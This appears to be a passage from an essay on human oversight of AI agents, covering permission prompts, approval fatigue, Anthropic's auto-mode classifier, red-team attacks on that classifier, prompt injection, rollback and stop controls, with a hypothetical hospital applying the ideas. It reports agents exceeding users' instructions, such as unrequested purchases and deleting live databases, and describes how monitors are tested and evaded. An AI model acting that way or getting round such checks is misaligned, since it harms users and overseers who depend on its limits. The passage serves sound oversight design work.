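Refusing an action stops the work, and somebody then has to sort it out. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. The user's instructions required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those instructions. Each prompt described the action in plain language. People who had to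 approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Nearly nine in ten allowed an unrequested call to the airport, while only one in five allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

Some of these approvals were probably reasonable, because a traveller may want insurance she didn't ask for. The study therefore measures whether people hold an agent to its instructions, not whether they catch harm. It suggests that people will let an agent exceed its instructions when the extra action looks helpful, even if they understand what the action is.

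### Anthropic's experiment

The most direct test of the argument comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

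The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier (an automated check that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) reviews actions instead of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the rest:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
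|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), which is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. If testers' misses were unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught fewer, so they did worse on these commands than on the ones it caught. The counts are small, so the exact gap is uncertain. People might also look harder at a shorter list of prompts that a classifier had already screened, but the experiment didn't test this.

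If a tester had the final say and could release commands that the classifier had blocked, the same behavior as in the experiment would have let 800 of them through. A hospital that adds a pharmacist to an automated check should therefore specify whether she can only hold orders or can also release ones that the check has stopped. She will sometimes need to release them, because automated checks make mistakes too, but doing so should take more effort than a click.

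The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This pattern is known as approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. At 30 seconds per order, a pharmacist would reach her fiftieth prompt in 25 minutes. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start.

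Anthropic's post doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so the experiment gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. If testers refused 3% of safe commands, the same rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, their *d′*, the measure of how well a reviewer separates harmful actions from sound ones, would be about 0.8. The invented pharmacist, with a *d′* of about 2.5, would catch about 73% of harmful actions at the same false-alarm rate. On this assumption, testers missed so much mainly because they could not tell, or did not check, which commands were dangerous, rather than because they were reluctant to click "no".

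### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of the system, which sorts actions into three tiers by risk. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead, as do actions that match narrow rules the user has set. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because version control software keeps the earlier copies. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to the classifier.

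The classifier is itself a language model, and it works in two stages. A fast filter gives a single yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and can clear it. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | What the rate measures | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
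| 10,000 ordinary actions by staff agents | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through more dangerous actions. The 17% figure is the closest to real use, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's history.

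If a medication classifier performed this well, it would catch about eight of the ten harmful orders a day and raise 40 false alarms, compared with 500 from the hypothetical pharmacist. But the design may not transfer to medication orders. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its lookups. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and leaving out the results keeps hostile text in a file or web page from reaching it. The classifier can work without this information because its main task is to check whether the user authorised the action. Whether 6 mg of warfarin is safe, however, depends on a laboratory result, which this design would leave out. A hospital classifier would need to get that result directly from the patient's record.

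Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tried to defeat the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

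Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so this result is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

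When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This is a sensible limit on an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions, but it hands the decisions to a person who may not have answered a prompt for hours, when something has probably gone wrong. Bainbridge described the same difficulty with operators who take over a failing plant.

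### Evidence from ordinary use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode outside the experiment. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

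These figures support the experiment but could not replace it. Users chose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the monitoring flagged the two modes for different reasons. Finally, the figures rely on the model's judgment of what counted as serious or unrequested, and a human grader might not agree with it.

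The experiment's main weakness is its setting. Testers had no stake in the code and may have been less careful about deleting an imaginary database than developers would be with their own work. Knowing that they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful. The commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, which favors a classifier with a written list of things to block. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it wanted to make the default. It made the product the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

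Even if the real figure were several times higher than 13.6%, a permission prompt would not be a dependable safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In its earlier post, the company calls auto mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. These statements fit the data if careful reviewers exist but are rare. A hospital can't assume that its pharmacists are among them until it has tested them.

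People's habits also change as they gain experience. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

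That reading is plausible but not proven. Someone who approves every step has less reason to interrupt, so interruptions would rise when approval stopped even if people watched no more closely. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study does not show how many harmful actions people caught by either method.

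### When adding a person helps

Anthropic's result fits a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

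The average combines gains and losses. Where people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI system was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI system alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81%, the AI system 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI system 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI system.

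In over 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input. The losses therefore apply most directly to a pharmacist who can both release orders that an automated check has held and hold orders that it has approved. If she can only add holds, she can't lower the share of harmful orders stopped, though she may delay sound ones. The experiments also predate most current agents and vary widely, so their averages poorly predict what will happen on any particular ward. The hospital can still draw on them by measuring, before it designs the screen, how well pharmacists and the automated check each perform alone on the same orders.

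In one version of a more recent experiment by Yan, a model reviewed an agent's 18 actions and sent ten to the user for approval. These included all seven that exceeded the instructions, but people approved 46% of those seven. Automatically blocking all ten would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the 11 actions the user needed.

### Asking about fewer actions

The obvious way to reduce the number of prompts is to require approval only for actions that would do serious harm and can't be reversed. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, proposes ranking a bank's decisions by their effect on customers, the money at risk, how reversible they are and how uncertain the system is. It cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable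 running costs of one customer-service agent, which is a financial reason to be selective.

Suppose the hospital requires approval only for the 500 orders a day that involve drugs such as insulin and blood thinners, and these include seven of the ten harmful orders. At two minutes per order, the review takes about 17 hours of work a day instead of 333. The share of harmful orders among those the pharmacist reads rises from 0.1% to 1.4%. If she catches 80% of the harmful orders she reads, she would catch between five and six of the seven. The other three never reach her, so the hospital needs some other protection for them, such as a fixed dose limit or a way of undoing the change before the dose is due.

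Actions should be ranked by whether they could weaken the controls on the system, as well as by how reversible they are. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations with agents. The agents can edit files in the user's project folders but must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a small edit there could change an agent's own permissions and remove the need to ask about anything else. The hospital's AI system should likewise need approval to change its own dose limits, even if the change would be easy to reverse.

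Practitioners already work roughly this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that they judge a permission by its scope, the task and the environment, as well as its type. However, 22.4% of survey respondents refused blanket permission and preferred to answer each time. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who goes back to checking each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at a health technology company set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. This evidence shows what users choose, but not whether their checks catch problems.

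There is little experimental evidence on reducing the number of prompts, and it is discouraging. Yan had a third group set four standing rules, each to "allow", "ask" or "never". Prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreach it was asked about. Eighteen actions may be too few for fatigue to set in, so the study can't show what fewer prompts would do over a full shift. Yan also assigned some later participants to this group without randomising. Still, "ask" postpones a decision that the hospital could often make better in advance. If no patient should ever receive more than a certain dose, the rule for exceeding that dose should be "never".

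### Approving a plan

People seem to review plans much more critically than permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans arrive less often than prompts, state their purpose, and come before anyone has put much effort into the work.

However, developers who reject a plan haven't necessarily caught a danger. They also reject plans because they dislike the approach or forgot to mention something, and no one has run an equivalent of the dangerous-command experiment on plans. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, and 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. A plan can reveal both mistakes. Only 34% had intervened over a risky or destructive command, which a plan may not mention.

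Plans also need enforcement, because agents often depart from them. The hospital could let a pharmacist approve a plan to halve one drug's dose for 40 named patients, and have the software block any change outside that plan. She would read one proposal carefully instead of answering 40 prompts. But if she misses an error, it affects all 40 patients, so such plans need a limit on how many patients one approval can cover.

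### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface that makes people think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and, for example, a "time-out" before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such steps on people making decisions with AI recommendations. One version required people to decide for themselves before they saw the recommendation. Others made them wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance significantly more than showing explanations did.

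People tended to trust and like a system less when its design improved their performance. The improvement was larger for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can increase mental load and worsen performance.

In the hospital, the pharmacist could enter the dose she would prescribe before the screen shows the AI system's dose. The software would compare the two and hold the order if they differed by more than a set amount. This replaces a vigilance task, which people do badly, with one pharmacists train for, and keeps their skill in use. The method would be far too slow for 10,000 orders but might suit the few hundred riskiest. It works better for doses than for shell commands, because a developer can rarely write the right command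 before seeing the agent's version.

### A second reviewer

Hospitals already ask a second person to check some high-risk drugs. If two pharmacists each catch 80% of harmful orders and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%. But if either can hold an order, the share of sound orders held by mistake rises from 5% to nearly 10%, or from about 500 a day to about 970.

The 96% is a best case, because reviewers with the same training looking at the same screen tend to miss the same things. A second pharmacist who can see that the first has approved an order may also check it less carefully, and the first may rely on the second to catch mistakes, as could happen in the hiring system that Gaube and colleagues examined. The second check is more useful if she can't see the first decision and uses different information, such as the laboratory record instead of the AI system's summary.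 Hiding the first decision requires only a software change. Where the law requires a human reviewer, this independence matters more to patients than the number of people who sign off.

### Planting test cases

Even with these remedies, the hospital can count the harmful orders its pharmacists stop, but it learns of the ones they miss only if a patient comes to harm and someone traces the cause. Airport security addresses this problem with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, then tells the screener that the weapon was artificial and whether he found it.

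Planted cases measure the hit rate directly, give reviewers feedback, and make dangerous items less rare. Psychologists have found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones in visual searches. This may partly explain why Yan's participants, who faced seven unrequested actions among 18, blocked so many more than Anthropic's testers, who faced one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary prompts. The two studies also differed in many other ways, including the people, the wording and what counted as a failure.

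Anthropic's experiment was a planted test, and a hospital could copy its method. The software would show a pharmacist a fake order for a tenfold overdose, record her answer, and discard the order whatever she decided. If she caught 40 of 50 planted errors, her hit rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Her false-alarm rate would be the share of sound orders that she held over the same period.

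The false orders must resemble the AI system's real mistakes, or pharmacists will learn to recognise the fakes and the measured hit rate will be too high. They must also be unable to reach the ward, so they should exist only on the review screen and never in the patient's record. Reviewing each one takes time away from real orders, so a hospital might begin with two or three per shift.

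## Stopping, overriding and undoing

Spotting a harmful order protects the patient only if the pharmacist can then do something about it. "Correction" can mean at least seven different things, and each leaves something uncorrected:

| Form | Hospital example | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Pause: suspend work and resume later | Hold all changes for one ward until the laboratory's computers are back | Changes already made |
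| Stop: end the work until someone restarts it | Shut the AI system down | Changes already made or half made |
| Override: replace one output | Set a warfarin dose back from 6 mg to 3 mg | The next patient's order |
| Edit a plan: change steps not yet taken | Remove three patients from a list of 40 | Steps already taken |
| Take over: do the task by hand for a while | Set every dose on one ward personally | The fault that made this necessary |
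| Undo: reverse an effect | Recall tablets that the pharmacy has sent out | The cause of the error |
| Change the system: prevent a repeat | Correct a faulty rule about kidney function | Patients already harmed by the old rule |

Whether a correction is an override or an undo depends on when it is made. If a dose has been changed from 3 mg to 6 mg, setting it back works only if the nurse hasn't yet given the 6 mg. After that, someone has to reverse the effect on the patient.

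If a hospital gives a pharmacist only a stop button and she sees one wrong dose, she must either let it through or shut down a system that handles 10,000 orders a day.

### Intervenability

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) describes the options between these extremes. He defines an intervention as an exceptional, temporary change to what an automated system does, after which the system carries on as before. This excludes complete shutdowns and permanent changes to the system, the latter of which he calls reconfiguration. A system has intervenability if its interface supports the full range of useful interventions, including ways to end and reverse them.

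One of Herrmann's examples is the emergency brake assistant in trucks, which can brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway just in front. Some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, then restores it and tells the driver. He also notes that people avoid an emergency stop when restarting is slow or costly, so they may let a faulty process run.

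Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels according to how much planning they demand. In the hospital, they might look like this:

1. Hold an order until a new laboratory result arrives, then let the system decide again.
2. Change the dose for this patient.
3. Correct the patient's weight for this order and let the system recalculate.
4. Change a warning threshold as an experiment, and check whether the new value would have missed past errors.
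5. Suspend automatic dose increases for one group of patients until Monday.
6. Suspend several connected processes, such as warfarin and antibiotic changes, while allowing for their effects on each other.

A low level doesn't mean a low risk, since holding an urgent antibiotic takes almost no planning.

He also sets seven requirements for the interface:

- People can easily find what they need to decide whether and how to intervene, without having to remember the system's earlier state.
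- Everyone affected can tell when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control.
- The controls are quick to reach and easy to use.
- People can end an intervention quickly and undo its effects.
- The software records interventions and their effects, and staff can add their reasons.
- People can choose among the levels that suit the work.
- People can intervene separately in what the system senses, decides and does.

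The second requirement matters on a ward because the pharmacist and the nurse work from different screens. If a dose disappears from the nurse's list, she needs to know whether the pharmacist has put it on hold or the software has lost it. The last requirement lets the pharmacist correct a wrong weight once, without recalculating every dose that depends on it.

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions. He says no empirical studies support the requirements yet. He has found no complete intervention interface to test, and rare, unexpected problems are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. His list is therefore best used as a design checklist. He adds that many employees will only dare to reject an AI system's output if their organisation backs them, and an interface cannot provide that backing.

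### The time condition

Even a well-designed control fails if the correction comes too late. Measured from the moment the system makes the error, five stages must together take less time than the error takes to cause harm:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{effect}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The last stage on the left is easy to forget. A pharmacist may have acted by the time she hangs up, but the correction takes effect only when the right nurse withholds the tablet.

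Suppose one order is due in ten minutes, and another goes straight to an infusion pump that will deliver a harmful amount within ten seconds. Some plausible but invented times, in seconds, are:

| Stage | Due in ten minutes, hold button | Due in ten minutes, phone call | Pump, ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 120 | 120 | 3 |
| Understand | 90 | 90 | 5 |
| Decide | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Act | 10 | 90 | 1 |
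| Take effect | 10 | 180 | 1 |
| **Total** | **260** | **510** | **12** |
| **Time to harm** | **600** | **600** | **10** |

The button and the phone call both work for the tablet if the pharmacist is free. If she first has to spend five minutes on another alarm, the button still works with 40 seconds to spare, but the phone call comes three and a half minutes too late. For the pump, she would be too late even if she were already looking at the right screen.

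Average review times can mislead. If one review in ten takes longer than ten minutes, one harmful order in ten will still reach the patient, even if the pharmacist recognises every error. The hospital needs to time the slow reviews, including those during the morning round and at shift changes.

When people cannot act fast enough to prevent harm, designers can have the system delay or block risky changes. An infusion pump could continue at the old rate until someone confirms the new one, or a fixed limit could block a dangerous rate automatically. Delay can also be dangerous, because a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing may need the new rate immediately.

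### The Uber test vehicle

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) supports this timeline:

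| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| 2.0 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for one second |
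| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software begins a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away, at 39 mph |

The operator could take control immediately by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a red knob. An attentive driver would have had 1.9 seconds to see the woman, understand the danger, decide and brake. The NTSB concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

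But the design gave the operator almost no help in detecting the danger. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It detected the emergency 0.8 seconds after the last chance to stop, and the alert came a second after that. Uber had added this one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software also would not brake hard just to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision. Uber had disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

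Uber relied on an operator to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to recognise an emergency without an alert. It expected her to intervene only if a collision was imminent, and waiting to be sure of that would have used up some of the 1.9 seconds. But she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a video. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight and lack of protection against automation complacency as contributing factors. Less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

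Uber later removed the suppression, kept Volvo's systems switched on and allowed hard braking to soften a collision. It told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. If Uber's estimate is right, the software would have reacted before an attentive driver could be expected to see the woman.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Uber's operator was looking away, but even people trying hard to correct a system can run out of time. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. This triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

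The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019 while the investigations were still under way, describes two controls. Pilots could stop or reverse stabiliser movement with switches on their control wheels. This overrode MCAS only briefly, because MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. Separate cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor from both MCAS and the pilots, who then had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

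Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and respond correctly. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash, by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), found that Boeing had assumed this response would come within three seconds, according to AirInsight, which quotes the report. ThePrint gives the assumption as one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. The accident crew took up to eight seconds to make their first response, using the switches on the control wheel. A different crew, who had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before, took three minutes and 40 seconds to halt MCAS, although Boeing's assumption covered only the pilots' first response and not the time they would need to shut MCAS off.

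Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator, but only with the stabiliser movement. The real fault also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing also hadn't tested repeated activations. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, though only partly for the last few.

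The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but left the aircraft trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. The switches also disconnected the motor the pilots would normally have used to undo that trim. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had instructed pilots to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight, but flight data suggest that someone switched the motor back on about 32 seconds before impact and briefly raised the nose. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed it down again.

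Automatic resumption can therefore be dangerous, even though it would solve the problem of the forgotten brake assistant. If the pharmacist lowers a warfarin dose and the AI system rereads the same wrong laboratory result, it may raise the dose again an hour later. Her override should last until someone deals with the cause, and the screen should show that it is still in force. The hospital should also time its pharmacists with all the other alerts switched on, since the NTSB found that Boeing had not accounted for how other alerts would affect pilots.

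### Making actions reversible

Software can give people more time by making actions easier to take back. Suppose an agent wants to double a patient's warfarin dose. The software around it can provide four kinds of protection, in this order:

1. **Dry run.** The software works out what the change would do and displays the result without changing anything. The pharmacist might see that the same rule would affect 12 other patients. A dry run can miss effects that the software doesn't model. For example, the tested version of *POLAR* (2026), a system that blocks risky agent actions, checks proposed actions against the current state but does not simulate the complete state afterwards.
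2. **Staging.** The software writes the change to a separate copy of the order for review. Before updating the live record, it checks that nobody has altered that record in the meantime.
3. **Snapshot.** The software saves the affected records just before the live change so that it can restore them. A snapshot that the agent cannot alter also helps if the agent deletes a live database, as Replit's coding agent did in 2025. But restoring an entire hospital database would erase an allergy that a nurse had just entered, so the software should restore as few records as possible.
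4. **Delayed commitment.** The software accepts the new dose but waits, perhaps for five minutes, before sending it to the dispensing cabinet. Anyone who cancels in that time prevents the effect entirely. Email programs use the same method to let people "unsend" a message.

The software must also restore the agent's context, its record of events. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes this context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, where only some changes are reversible. If the software restores the 3 mg order but not the context, the agent may go on choosing other drugs as if the patient were taking 6 mg. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and keeps a memory of the failed attempt for the agent to use when it tries again.

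None of this works once the effect is outside the software's control. Engineers then use a compensating transaction, a new action that counteracts the old one. The idea comes from 1980s database research, which introduced the saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga splits a long job into small transactions and gives each its own compensating operation.

In the hospital, the agent might change the order, have the pharmacy send tablets, and then update the nurse's schedule. If the schedule update fails, the software works backwards, recalling the tablets and then restoring the old order. Each compensating step should be safe to repeat, because the connection may fail before the software receives confirmation that the step succeeded. Repeating "set the dose to 3 mg" is harmless, but running "halve the dose" twice on a 6 mg dose leaves the patient on 1.5 mg.

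Compensating for an action often fails to restore the original state. Vitamin K counteracts warfarin, but it takes hours to work, and too much can leave a patient at risk of clots. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore classifies actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, suggest that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

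Someone has to make sure these classifications are correct. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that every tool call include a statement of how reversible it is. It also notes a warning in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, not to trust labels such as "destructive" unless they come from a trusted source. Letting a language model choose the compensating operation is also risky. *Robust Agent Compensation* criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a model to find the right operation and its inputs, which the model could invent. A hospital would do better to have pharmacists write and test these operations in advance.

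Undoing one agent's work may also interfere with another's. If one agent raises a warfarin dose and another agent then stops an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, reversing only the first change could leave the patient with too little protection against clots. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* notes that rollback may need coordination when agents work at the same time.

Rollback is still rare in research on agents that keep memories between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. Commercial systems may offer it more often, but a hospital should ask for a demonstration before relying on it.

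### Stopping partway

Stopping an agent partway through a task could be worse than letting it finish. Suppose the agent is switching a patient from one blood thinner to another. It cancels the old drug, and the pharmacist presses stop before the agent orders the new one, leaving the patient with no protection against clots. Ordering the new drug first doesn't solve the problem, because a stop after that step would leave the patient on both drugs, with a risk of serious bleeding.

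Shavit and colleagues give a milder example, in which someone shuts down an agent after it has sent two of five meeting invitations. They suggest that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that tells the two recipients the meeting may not happen. They acknowledge that fallbacks become harder to prepare as tasks grow more complex, and that some would need a second agent to carry them out.

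The software can treat both blood thinner changes as one transaction, so that the record shows either the old drug or the new one. Where the steps involve several systems, the pharmacist may need a choice of stop controls. She could use "Finish this patient, then stop" when the fault is unrelated to the current order, and "Stop now and restore" when the new drug is itself the mistake. The screen should show what each choice would leave in place, because she won't have time to work it out from a log.

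A stop control should work through equipment or software that the AI system can't change or delay, because whatever has gone wrong with the system may also affect how it responds to a request to stop. The control must also stop any agents the system has started. Shavit and colleagues recommend that more than one party be able to shut an agent down, including the company that runs it and the operator of the computers it runs on. In the hospital, this could mean letting a ward manager block the system's changes if the pharmacist is unavailable.

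### Corrections that persist

Herrmann uses an office coffee machine to explain why it matters how long a correction lasts. If one person turns a knob for a stronger cup, the next person expects the usual strength. If the knob changed every later cup, it would reconfigure the machine, and the next person might not know. An AI system can preserve a correction in its memory, rules or training data, and in each case a correction that was right for one decision can cause an error in a later one.

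The agent's memory is the easiest part to overlook. For example, a pharmacist might halve a dose because a patient's kidneys are temporarily failing, and the agent might store a note that this patient needs half doses. If the note remains after the kidneys recover, the patient will get too little of the drug on the next admission. Recording the reason and an expiry date with the correction would let the software prompt someone to check whether it still applies.

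Rules affect more people. Suppose engineers add a rule that prevents two of the ten harmful errors a day but makes one in every 1,000 sound orders harmful. With about 10,000 sound orders a day, the rule would add about ten errors, for a net increase of eight. The engineers might still consider it a success if they checked only the cases that had prompted the change.

Herrmann suggests retraining the system on recorded interventions, but this can spread the reviewer's own mistakes. The pharmacist described earlier, with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, flags eight harmful orders and about 500 sound ones. If she reversed all of them and the hospital trained the system on her reversals, 98% of those examples would label a sound order as wrong. The two harmful orders she missed would count as sound. Someone therefore has to confirm each correction before it becomes a training example.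 Herrmann says that an organisation may require an expert's agreement before changes from retraining take effect.

Herrmann recommends a permanent change when people keep making the same intervention, and leaving the system alone when the problem is rare. Frequent intervention is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the system is wrong, because pharmacists with the same training may share the same mistaken habit. He wants the people who intervene often to help decide on the change, and all users to be told about it. A permanent change can also alter the effect of a familiar intervention. For example, a pharmacist used to halving one drug's dose by hand could halve it a second time after engineers have built the reduction into the system.

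Correcting an error does not undo the orders it has already produced. *Always-On Agents* proposes linking every effect outside the system to the records that justified it. If a hospital laboratory discovers that a machine misread kidney function on Tuesday, the hospital could find every dose based on those results, including doses for patients who have already gone home.

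## Designing success paths

Any of the corrections described so far may be unavailable when someone needs it. The pharmacist's hold button depends on the order software, her phone call depends on a nurse answering, and an antidote that takes hours to work is too slow for a patient who needs treatment within minutes. Nuclear engineers prepare for this by listing the functions that keep a plant safe, then providing more than one way to perform each one.

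A plant's safety functions are the things that must keep happening, and a success path is a set of equipment, people and steps sufficient to achieve one of them. Removing heat from a reactor's core is a safety function, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A pump, its power supply, the pipes and the operator who starts the pump can together form one success path for removing that heat.

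*The Critical Safety Functions and Plant Operation* (Corcoran, Porter and colleagues, 1981) identifies ten safety functions and notes that plants have two or more potential ways to achieve them. Which path works depends on what equipment is operable and whether plant conditions are within the range it can handle. For example, a pump built for low pressure can't force water into a reactor at high pressure.

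"Success path" is a term from the nuclear industry that is not yet standard in AI. AI developers more often speak of fallbacks, safe modes or escalation, and they usually mean a single route. The nuclear term is useful because designers who use it have to say what each route is supposed to achieve and what else could achieve it.

### Acting before the diagnosis

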